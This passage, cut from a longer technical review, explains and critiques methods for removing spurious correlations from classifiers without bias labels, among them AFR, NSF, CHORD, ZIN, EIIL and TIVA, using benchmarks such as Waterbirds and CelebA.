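$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

Here $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, which balances the classes, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly AFR favours poorly predicted examples. With $\gamma=0$ only class balancing remains. With $\gamma=4.4$, a duck in the woods with $\hat p=0.05$ has about 52 times the weight of a duck on a lake with $\hat p=0.95$. AFR then freezes the encoder and minimises

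$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi)+\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ are the new last-layer weights and $\hat\phi$ the original ones. The second term penalises large departures from the original layer, so that the layer doesn't adapt too closely to a few images.

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* reports that at $\gamma=4.4$ each of the four Waterbirds groups had between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the images range from 1.2% to 73%. This is close to the balance that DFR gets from bias labels. However, 20% of the 56 water birds on land is about 11 photographs, and these have at least 15% of the weight. Such a small sample is less of a problem for a last layer, which has far fewer parameters than a whole network, but 11 photographs can't represent much variety.

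Wrong class labels remain a problem, because AFR gives close to the maximum weight to any example whose label gets a very low probability from the network. AFR also needs bias labels for the validation data, because it uses worst-group accuracy to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

### Neutralising the stronger feature

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use distances between features instead of prediction errors. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), starts with the centroid of each class, which is the average of its examples' features. Most water birds in the training data are on water, so the centroid for water birds also reflects the water. A duck in the woods may then be closer to the centroid for land birds than to the one for water birds. NSF treats any such outlier as a possible bias-conflicting example.

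A simple model shows when this works. Let the class be $y=\pm1$ and the bias source $a=\pm1$, where $a=y$ with probability $\rho$. An example has the features $x=(Ba,\,y,\,\delta)$, in which $B$ is the strength of the bias feature and $\delta$ is noise. The centroid of class $y$ is $C_y=((2\rho-1)By,\,y,\,0)$. Subtracting the squared distance to the other class's centroid from the squared distance to the example's own gives

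$$d=\lVert x-C_y\rVert^2-\lVert x-C_{-y}\rVert^2=-4\left[1+(2\rho-1)B^2\,ay\right]$$

For a bias-aligned example, $ay=1$ and $d$ is negative. For a bias-conflicting example, $ay=-1$ and $d$ is positive exactly when $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$. If the bias source matches the class in 95% of examples, $B$ has to exceed 1.05, which means the bias feature has to be only slightly stronger than the intended one. At 60%, $B$ has to exceed 2.24, and at 50% no value of $B$ is large enough.

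Once NSF has split each class in two, it averages the features of each part and takes the midpoint of the two averages. In the simple model, the bias feature is $+B$ in one part and $-B$ in the other, so it is zero at the midpoint. NSF then learns how much to shrink each feature so that all the examples in a class move toward this midpoint. It should shrink the bias feature to zero, because that feature varies within a class, and leave the intended feature unchanged, because its value is already at the midpoint. NSF then trains a new last layer on the shrunken features, drawing equally from the majority examples and from the outliers that moved back to their own class.

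Li and colleagues tested whether the split matters on Waterbirds by replacing the members of both parts with random ones. The resulting transformation gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 91.1% for the original split, so a useful correction depends on how NSF divides the class.

Real features, unlike those in the model, can respond to both the bird and the background, and shrinking such a feature removes some of each. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by learning two sets of features on top of a frozen network, one for the class and one for the suspected bias. They then remove from each set the directions it shares with the other. They still have to guess the bias first, by looking for visual concepts that strongly influence a biased classifier.

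### CHORD and its several encoders

NSF looks for the bias only in the features of the network it is correcting, where other differences between images may hide it. Its successor, CHORD, which comes from much the same team, also looks in the features of other networks. It works as follows:

1. CHORD passes each labelled image through the biased target network and through several outside encoders, all frozen. For photographs there are usually six. Some of them, such as DINO, learned from images alone, and others, such as CLIP, from images with text. An optional extra set of features comes from rescaling those of the target network so that small differences within a class count for more.
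2. In each set of features, it applies NSF's distance rule to split every class into majority examples and outliers. It keeps only the lists of which images fall in which part, so the different encoders' features need not be comparable.
3. It tests each split in the target network's own features. It finds the midpoint between the two parts of each class and learns how to shrink the features toward these midpoints. An outlier survives if it was also an outlier in the target network's features and is now closest to its own class.
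4. It gives each surviving example a weight that depends on how many splits support it.
5. It trains a new last layer on batches drawn half from the surviving examples, according to their weights, and half from the target network's majority examples.

The method uses the outside encoders only during training. It gets candidate places to look from these encoders and uses the target network's features to choose which to use.

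The weight in step 4 is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v:\,i\in R_v}\frac{1}{K_v\,n_{v,y_i}}$$

where $V$ is the number of splits with survivors, $R_v$ is the set of survivors from split $v$, $K_v$ is the number of classes among them, and $n_{v,y_i}$ is the number of survivors in the example's class. Suppose three splits have survivors from both classes. A duck that survives in one split with 9 other water birds and in another with 39 has the weight $\frac13(\frac1{20}+\frac1{80})$, or 0.021. A duck that survives only in the larger set has a weight of 0.004, so CHORD draws the first duck five times as often.

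The test in step 3 could help with wrong class labels, which badly harm Just Train Twice. A duck on a lake mislabelled "land bird" is an outlier in its labelled class. Shrinking the background features doesn't move it toward the land birds, because it still looks like a duck, so CHORD should leave it out. Shrinking them should move a correctly labelled duck in the woods back toward the water birds, so CHORD should keep it.

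In the closest experiment in the CHORD paper, Li and colleagues corrupted a split instead of the class labels. On CelebA, they added one CLIP-based split to the target network's own. With the original split, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% whether or not they applied the test in step 3. With a random split, it was 77.1% without the test and 83.4% with it. The test therefore recovers much of the accuracy lost to a bad split, but its effect when class labels are wrong is still unknown.

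### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Li and colleagues report. Evidential Alignment, another recent method, uses the model's uncertainty to find and reduce its bias.

| Method | Bias labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Tuning (Waterbirds, CelebA) | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
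| NSF | None listed | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| Evidential Alignment | None listed | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| CHORD | None listed | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| DFR | Last-layer training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

CHORD improves greatly on ERM and scores higher than Group DRO on every benchmark except MultiNLI. On CelebA it leads Group DRO by only 0.2 points, which is less than CHORD's standard deviation of 0.5 across ten retrainings of the last layer on the same encoder. When Li and colleagues trained three encoders from different random seeds, the average was 88.6%. CHORD also improved on ERM with a vision transformer in place of the usual image network, raising worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 89.4% on Waterbirds and from 39.7% to 87.4% on CelebA. Li and colleagues also report gains on chest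 X-rays and recorded speech.

CHORD's lead over earlier label-free methods is smaller than the paper suggests. Its mean over the four benchmarks is 84.49%, which the paper compares with 82.01% for NSF, a lead of 2.5 points. But Evidential Alignment has 82.83% in the same table, which reduces the lead to 1.7 points. The table also lists Correct-N-Contrast as label-free, with 88.8% on CelebA. CHORD beats the best earlier label-free score on each benchmark by 0.9 points on Waterbirds, 0.3 on CelebA, 0.8 on MultiNLI and 0.3 on CivilComments, so its main advantage is that it does well on all four.

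These gains also come with some loss of average accuracy. On CelebA, it falls from 95.6% under ERM to 90.8%, so the overall error rate more than doubles, from 4.4% to 9.2%. Group DRO has nearly the same worst-group accuracy with an overall error rate of 7.1%. The loss is smaller on Waterbirds, where average accuracy falls from 97.3% to 95.5%, and is under one percentage point on MultiNLI.

To check whether the outside encoders contribute anything, Li and colleagues replaced all six of their splits on CelebA with random ones that had the same number of outliers in each class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the content of the splits matters. But the 14-point drop overstates what the encoders add, because using random splits is much worse than using none. Without outside encoders, CHORD scored 84.3%, the same as NSF. The encoders therefore add about five points, roughly half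 from including their surviving examples and half from the weights in step 4.

More encoders don't always help. Removing one, SwAV, left the CelebA score essentially unchanged at 89.1%, while removing another, Barlow Twins, lowered it to 86.9%. The encoders also bring in information from large outside datasets, which the older methods in the table didn't have, although this doesn't count as using bias labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that suitable encoders may be scarce in specialised fields.

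### Information in a balanced validation set

NSF and CHORD learn their corrections from the validation images rather than the training images. They use these images, with class labels but no bias labels, to find the outliers, shrink the features and retrain the last layer. This gives them an unusual advantage on Waterbirds, where half the validation images of each kind of bird show it on land and half on water.

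In the validation images, therefore, the background does not predict the class. A new last layer fitted to them gains little from using the background, even if nobody has tried to detect a bias. The situation is nearly the same in DFR, which uses bias labels to build a balanced set. On Waterbirds, the benchmark's creators had already balanced the backgrounds, and only the numbers of land birds and water birds remained unequal. The choice of images therefore carries the information in the bias labels, although the method never receives those labels.

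The results fit this explanation. DFR, which uses the bias labels, scores 92.9% on Waterbirds, almost the same as CHORD's 93.1%. The version of DFR that Yang and colleagues balanced only by class still reached 89.0%. If that version's held-out images were the standard validation set, retraining on a helpful set of images accounts for most of what the more elaborate methods achieve.

The NSF experiments lack a control that would separate the effect of NSF from the effect of the validation images it uses. Li and colleagues report 87.9% on Waterbirds when they only shrink the features, 86.9% when they only resample the examples, and 91.4% when they do both. Their baseline of 72.6% is identical to the figure Liu and colleagues published for ordinary training, so it doesn't appear to come from retraining the last layer on the validation images.

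The balanced images also create a problem for the theory behind the distance rule. In the simple model, a background that matches the bird half the time corresponds to $\rho=0.5$, where $d=-4$ for every example and the rule finds no outliers. The averages for land birds and water birds then contain the same mixture of backgrounds, so the background can't bring a duck closer to the land birds. Yet NSF and CHORD evidently do find useful outliers on Waterbirds, which the proof doesn't explain. Perhaps the background changes how strongly the encoder responds to the bird, an effect that the simple model leaves out.

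The CelebA result is better evidence for CHORD. CelebA consists of real photographs, and blond men are presumably still rare in its validation images. Retraining on those images without correction should preserve much of the bias, so CHORD's rise from 47.2% to 89.1% is harder to attribute to the validation set alone.

Balanced validation data can also help a method that uses them only for tuning. A network that relies on the background has lower average accuracy on such data, so choosing the model with the highest average accuracy favours networks that ignore it. Kirichenko and colleagues make a similar point about earlier methods, which they say were tuned on validation sets with many minority examples.

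A hospital that doesn't know which cue its model relies on can't prepare a validation set that balances that cue. A more realistic test of CHORD on Waterbirds would use held-out images in which the background matches the bird type 95% of the time, as in the training set. AFR already retrains on such images, although it needs bias labels for tuning. The test should also compare CHORD with a last layer retrained on the same images with only class balancing, to show how much CHORD adds.

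### When scores from different papers disagree

Most of the table above combines results from separate papers, and the same method can score very differently when different researchers run it. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran three of the standard methods themselves in *Rethinking Debiasing*. Their worst-group accuracies are shown below beside those that Li and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Method | Li and colleagues | Kuang and colleagues |
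|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 72.6% | 31.0% |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 91.4% | 83.5% |
| CelebA | ERM | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.9% | 91.5% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 68.1% | 76.4% |
| MultiNLI | Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 57.1% | 50.9% |
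| CivilComments | Just Train Twice | 69.3% | 59.5% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 69.9% | 80.2% |

The two Group DRO results on CivilComments are ten points apart. Different definitions of the groups probably don't explain this gap, although they did produce one of that size when Li and colleagues divided speakers into four age bands instead of two. Kuang and colleagues use the benchmark's usual 16 overlapping groups, and the 69.9% that Li and colleagues list matches the figure that Liu and colleagues compiled, apparently for the same 16 groups. Broader groups would also tend to raise the scores of all three methods, but in the experiments of Kuang and colleagues only Group DRO's score is higher; those of ERM and Just Train Twice are lower.

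Differences in training or tuning seem more likely. The Group DRO model of Kuang and colleagues has an average accuracy of 83.9% on CivilComments, compared with 88.9% for the one Li and colleagues list. The first model may give up more average accuracy to protect the worst group. Only a rerun with both sets of settings could confirm this.

The choice between the two figures changes the ranking. With 69.9% on CivilComments, Group DRO averages 81.98% over the four benchmarks, 2.5 points below CHORD's 84.49%. With 80.2%, it averages 84.55%, slightly above CHORD. Li and colleagues say they report the better of the published results and their own reproductions for each competing method. By that rule, they should have used 80.2%, provided that the groups are the same.

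Starting weights may explain part of the gap on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet, while Kuang and colleagues used random starting weights for their main Waterbirds experiments. If Kuang and colleagues did so here as well, their networks had to learn what a bird looks like from only 4,795 images. On CelebA, Learning from Failure scored 77.2% when Liu and colleagues ran it and 34.2% when Seo and colleagues did.

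Papers disagree about which methods used bias labels. The NSF paper lists Just Train Twice and AFR as needing none for validation, while the CHORD paper lists both as using them. The CHORD paper is right, since the makers of both methods describe tuning with bias labels. But it lists Correct-N-Contrast as needing none, although the AFR paper includes that method among those tuned with bias labels.

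Tables that combine such figures can show that debiasing greatly improves on ERM, but they can't reliably rank methods that are a point or two apart. To rank those methods, researchers need to run them with the same encoder, groups, validation images and tuning. Some comparisons within the CHORD paper nearly meet this standard. CHORD's score on CelebA rises from 84.3% to 89.1% when it adds the outside encoders, which is better evidence of progress than its 0.2-point lead over a Group DRO score from another paper.

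## Why training data alone cannot identify the bias

Every method described so far contains a rule for picking out the bias. In Just Train Twice, the bias is whatever the first network learns early. In NSF and CHORD, it is a feature strong enough to pull an example toward the centroid of the wrong class. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that without such a rule, a method can't find the bias from the training examples and their class labels alone, and gives an example small enough to check by hand.

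### Two explanations of the same data

Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green and has a class label of 0 or 1. The digit matches the label in 75% of the images. Each colour stands for one class, and the colour matches the label in 85%. The images come in equal numbers from two environments, but nobody has recorded which environment each image came from.

Two causal accounts fit these facts. In the first, the shape determines the label, except that 25% of the labels are wrong at random. The colour depends on the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. Colour might relate to the label differently in a third environment, so a classifier should rely on shape.

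In the second account, the colour determines the label, with 15% of the labels wrong. The shape depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. Here, a classifier should rely on colour.

Under both accounts, shape and colour agree with the label independently of each other, so the probabilities multiply. For example, the share of images in the first row where both agree is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

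| Account | Environment | Both agree | Only shape agrees | Only colour agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape determines label | 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| Shape determines label | 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| Shape determines label | Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Colour determines label | 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| Colour determines label | 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
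| Colour determines label | Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

The two pooled rows are identical. Both labels are equally common, so these four numbers fix the whole joint distribution of shape, colour and label. Someone who has only the pooled images can't tell the accounts apart, however many images there are. Environment labels would make it easy to tell them apart, because only one feature has the same agreement rate in both environments.

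The choice between the two accounts matters once the environment changes. Suppose that in a new environment the untrustworthy feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Under the first account, colour is untrustworthy, so a classifier that follows colour is right 10% of the time and one that follows shape is right 75% of the time. Under the second, shape is untrustworthy, and the figures are 85% for colour and 10% for shape. No rule based on these two features can score above about 55% under both accounts.

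### The test on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues built both versions of the dataset and trained networks on each. For reference, the first row of the table shows ordinary training on the intended feature alone. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) received the environment labels, while environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) had to infer environments.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
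|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, intended feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM does well on both versions. ERM and Learning from Failure mostly follow colour each time, and EIIL mostly follows shape.

The 21.2% for Learning from Failure needs a different explanation from the 17.8% for EIIL. When shape is the intended feature, colour is the bias and, in earlier experiments by Nam and colleagues, was also easier to learn. The method's main assumption, that the bias is the easier feature, therefore seems to favour the correct one of the two accounts, but the method still fails. One possible reason is that a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, whereas the original digits had clean labels.

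### How IRM and EIIL work

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM in 2019. It looks for a representation on which a single final classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. The practical version, as Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, present it, minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert_{w=1}\Big]$$

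where $\Phi$ is the network, $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a number that multiplies the network's output scores. If making all the scores a little larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the network pays a penalty. The setting $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty.

In the first account, shape is the intended feature. A network that follows colour is right 85% of the time overall, so on the pooled data it does best by giving its answer a probability of 0.85. That is too confident in environment 1, where colour is right 80% of the time, and not confident enough in environment 2, where it is right 90% of the time. The gradients are +0.087 and −0.087. Shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so a network that follows it with a probability of 0.75 has a gradient of zero in each. Colour still gives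 the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so $\lambda$ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh that advantage.

EIIL replaces the environment labels with inferred ones. It trains a reference network in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then sorts the training examples into two environments to maximize the penalty for this network. Finally, it trains a new network with IRM or Group DRO on the inferred environments. Creager and colleagues prove that, if the reference network uses only the spurious feature, the penalty is largest when one environment contains the examples where that feature agrees with the label and the other contains the rest.

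On the digits, the reference network relies mostly on colour because colour is the stronger cue. EIIL therefore separates the 85% of images whose colour agrees with the label from the 15% whose colour doesn't. Colour now predicts the label correctly for every image in the first environment and for none in the second. Shape is correct for 75% of the images in each environment (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so it looks stable, and IRM keeps shape and discards colour.

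This is the correct choice under the first account. Under the second, EIIL receives data with the same distribution, makes the same split and discards the feature it should have kept. If the reference network had used shape, colour would have been right 85% of the time in both groups, and EIIL would have discarded shape. The outcome depends on which feature the reference network uses. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs either advance knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it. They found that EIIL improved on ERM on Waterbirds, where the reference network used a mixture of bird and background, but their proof doesn't guarantee the best split in such a case.

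### What the theorem rules out

Theorem 1 in the ZIN paper generalises the example to any distribution of inputs and class labels that is pooled from several environments and in which the spurious features are related to the class. For any such distribution, another causal account produces exactly the same distribution but has a different set of trustworthy features, meaning direct causes of the label. That set includes something that was spurious in the original account.

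This means that no procedure given only pooled examples with class labels can always find the right features. More data, a larger network or better optimisation can't help. Nor can a validation set drawn from the same pool, since its distribution is also the same under both accounts. Training accuracy doesn't show the failure either. EIIL's was 72.5% on the version where it succeeded and 74.0% on the version where it failed.

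A method can still succeed under the theorem if its built-in assumption is true. Learning from Failure assumes that the bias is easier to learn. If it is, the order in which a network learns the two features can reveal which one is the bias. But researchers can't confirm this assumption from the training data. If a network learns colour before shape, they can conclude that colour is easier to learn, but not that it is the bias, because in the second version of the digits the easier feature is also the right one.

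The theorem also doesn't imply that both accounts are equally believable. Anyone who knows about birds knows that a sparrow beside a lake is still a land bird, and a radiologist knows that a chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung. That knowledge comes from outside the training set, and bias labels are one way to supply it. A network can already detect the colour of a digit, so a colour label adds somebody's judgement that colour is the feature to distrust. The balanced validation images in Waterbirds supply similar information. A driving planner that learns only from recorded drives has the same limit.

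### Using time, place and other side information

Lin and colleagues propose using extra information about each example, such as its collection date or location. This requires less prior knowledge than environment labels, because nobody has to know in advance where one environment ends and another begins. In the digits example, if the two environments were two periods, the date of each image would be enough, because colour's agreement rate would change over time under the first account and shape's would change under the second.

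Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that uses the extra information $Z$ to divide the examples among $K$ environments. It solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{k}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{k}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

$\Phi$ is now the part of the network that extracts features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted only to environment $k$. $R$ is the loss on all the data, and $R_k$ is the part from environment $k$. The bracket measures how much the loss from an environment would fall if it had its own classifier. ZIN searches for the division into environments that makes this reduction largest, and for features that keep it small even under that division.

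Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the right features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

- Once the intended features are known, $Z$ gives no further information about the class.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes how that feature relates to the class.

They also show that ZIN fails if either condition is broken. The first condition rules out dividing the examples by label or, as EIIL does, assigning each example freely to an environment. Free assignment could put the digits whose shape predicts the label correctly in one environment and the rest in another, which would make shape look unstable too.

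An experiment with simulated data shows the practical difference. The spurious feature's reliability changed halfway through the training period, and ZIN received each example's time. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test environments. Its first two columns show how often each feature indicated the correct class in training.

| Spurious feature right | Intended feature right | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true environments |
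|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

EIIL helps most in the bottom row, where the spurious feature is much stronger than the intended one. In the top row, the intended feature is stronger and EIIL does far worse than ordinary training, presumably because its reference network relies on the intended feature and EIIL then discards it. ZIN stays within a point of IRM in every row, but this is close to an ideal case for ZIN because time was exactly what separated the environments.

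Lin and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiling on CelebA, with the person's sex as the bias source, and gave ZIN other annotated attributes such as "young" and "eyeglasses". In the worst test environment, ERM and ZIN with one attribute both had 47.6% accuracy. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on sex. Someone had to annotate these attributes, so ZIN avoids bias labels but needs other labels. One of the seven attributes was "high cheekbones", which may partly depend on whether the person is smiling, and that would break the first condition.

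Lin and colleagues' test on land cover is closer to deployment. Models had to identify the type of land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. On the African data, ERM scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the fact that climate helps predict land cover directly. EIIL did almost as well as ZIN with location, scoring 64.8% without any side information. On data from the training regions, ZIN scored 72.2% and ERM scored 75.9%.

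### Looking for side information inside the input

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid the need for separate side information. Its method, TIVA, searches the input itself for features that are independent of the class and uses them to infer environments. A date stamp in the corner of a photograph might be such a feature, if the date is unrelated to the kind of bird but tracks changes in photographers' habits.

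The argument uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Tan and colleagues assume *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, and not because several influences cancel out. Under this assumption, a feature that is independent of the class can't be an effect of the class. A standard property of causal graphs then implies that, once the direct causes of the class are known, the feature gives no further information about the class, which is ZIN's first condition. The second condition must still hold, so the input must contain features that are independent of the class but informative about how each spurious feature relates to the class.

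TIVA therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it adds assumptions that the theorem doesn't make. It has the advantage that researchers can test on the training data whether a feature is independent of the class, but a feature can pass this test and still be unsuitable for defining environments. In the coloured digits, for example, shape and colour point to the same class in 67.5% of the images in each class (both are right in 63.75% and both wrong in 3.75%), so whether they agree is independent of the class. But shape is right in 94% of the images where they agree and only 35% of the others. Using agreement to define environments would make both shape and colour look unstable. Faithfulness excludes such a feature by assumption, and researchers can't test that assumption on the training data.

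TIVA's results vary with the version used. On the CelebA smiling task, the version that selects from existing features had 45.7% accuracy in the worst test environment and the version that learns new features had 60.3%, compared with 47.6% for ERM. On land cover in Africa, both versions reached about 68.3%, ten points above ERM. Different inputs may explain part of that gap, because Tan and colleagues included location among TIVA's inputs and took the ERM figure from earlier work. Accuracy in the training regions fell from 75.9% to about 68%.

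### When inferred groups are good enough

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, start from groups that a method has already inferred and ask what those groups must be like. They assume that the intended and spurious features are independent of each other among examples of the same class. Under this assumption, they derive two necessary conditions:

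- *Falsity exposure.* Anything in the spurious features that helps to predict the class must relate to it differently in at least two groups. If some spurious cue behaves the same way in every group, the classifier has no reason to drop it.
- *Label balance.* The classes must have the same proportions in every group.

EIIL's groups meet both conditions on the usual coloured digits, which have one two-valued bias and equally common classes. On MultiNLI with two label classes, the groups clearly violate label balance, since the ratio of one class to the other was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. EIIL can also violate falsity exposure when the data contain a second, weaker bias.

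Chen and colleagues propose SCILL to meet both conditions. It divides the training examples by the output of a reference model until, within each group, that output no longer predicts the class. It then reweights the examples to balance the classes. They trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that treat shared words as proof that one sentence follows from the other. When trained with IRM's penalty and selected without using the test data, SCILL scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM.

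SCILL's guarantee requires a reference model that uses only spurious features. In the HANS experiment, the reference model learned from syntactic features that researchers had designed by hand to capture the bias, so much of the outside knowledge came from that design. On the digits, if the reference model relied on colour, SCILL would remove colour under both accounts, as EIIL does.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on graph data such as molecules, claims to resolve the ZIN counterexample. It requires that every spurious feature vary between environments, and that the intended and spurious features never be equally strong. But the coloured digits meet both requirements under both accounts. Colour is stronger than shape in all four environments in the first table, and the supposedly spurious feature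 varies between environments under each account. The pooled data are still identical, so these two requirements can't settle which feature to trust. The paper's theorem also needs an auxiliary model whose mistakes separate the spurious patterns properly, which is again an assumption about what the model has learned.

### Known environments must differ enough

Even correct environment labels may not be enough to identify the bias. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified setting with linear relationships and normally distributed features. In this setting, $\gamma$ measures how diverse the environments are. It is larger when the average value of a spurious feature, given the intended features, differs more between environments.

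In their main model, each spurious feature equals the label times a strength that depends on the environment, plus noise. If the strengths are the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the intended features. The digits behave the same way: if colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, environment labels would reveal nothing. When the strengths do differ, the number of examples needed from each environment grows as

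$$n^*\ \propto\ \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ is how many of them are intended, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Environments that differ half as much require four times as many examples. This formula also assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction. Two hospitals might differ greatly in how often they photograph patients with chest drains but print the same marker on their X-rays, in which case comparing them does nothing to expose the marker.

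Computation can be a further obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which an exhaustive search would find the intended feature from a manageable number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can. This result depends on an unproven hypothesis that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem of finding a few predictive features hidden among many. A well-known conjecture about finding hidden clusters in random networks motivates the hypothesis, but they don't claim to derive it from that conjecture. The result concerns the worst case, and they list several kinds of structure that make the intended feature easy to find. They suggest that Waterbirds and CelebA approximately have one of them.

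In their simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of intended features the method selected correctly from 20% to 100%. Their evidence from real photographs is less clear. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for IRM rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" setting, but the second setting also removed the shared bias from the training data. Accuracy for ERM, which ignores environments, rose even more, from 68% to 84%, so most of the improvement probably came from removing that bias.

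## Choosing and checking a model without bias labels

A validation set drawn from the same source as the training data can't show which of two predictive features is the bias, so it can be a poor basis for choosing between trained models. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using bias labels to tune Just Train Twice. Someone without those labels would normally use overall validation accuracy.

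Choosing settings by overall accuracy tends to select ones that hardly debias at all. With a repetition factor of 1, Just Train Twice is the same as ordinary training, which had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.3% for the tuned method. If the validation images have the same mix of groups as the training images, choosing the higher average means keeping the ordinary model and losing 14 points of worst-group accuracy.

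### Just Train Twice tuned both ways

In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tuned several label-free methods by overall validation accuracy. For Waterbirds, they reweighted the balanced validation images to match the training mix. Just Train Twice then reached 44.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 44.9% for ERM. On a reduced version of CelebA, Just Train Twice reached 37.8% and ERM 34.8%.

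They measure the cost of the missing labels with a ratio they call the *price of unawareness*:

$$\mathrm{PoU}=\frac{\text{best worst-group accuracy among all settings tried}}{\text{worst-group accuracy of the setting with the best validation accuracy}}$$

For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, the ratio was 1.36, so one of the settings tried would have scored about 60%, but the selection rule rejected it. For Learning from Failure on CelebA, the ratio was 1.68, so the rule selected a model that scored 40% over one that scored about 67%.

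The rule can also end training too soon. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, during part of training on Waterbirds, a network's accuracy rose on bias-conflicting validation images while it temporarily fell on bias-aligned ones. Because most images are bias-aligned, average accuracy fell too, so stopping at its peak would have missed the improvement.

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) also tuned Just Train Twice, first without bias labels and then with many different kinds of label. They gave four datasets the same bias.

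| Dataset | Class | Cue linked to the class | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

The cue matches the class in 87.5% of the training and validation examples (95% of those with one value of the second attribute and 80% of those with the other) and in half of the test examples. The results below are AUCs on the test data. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

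| Method and basis for selection | MNIST | CheXpert | CelebA | CivilComments |
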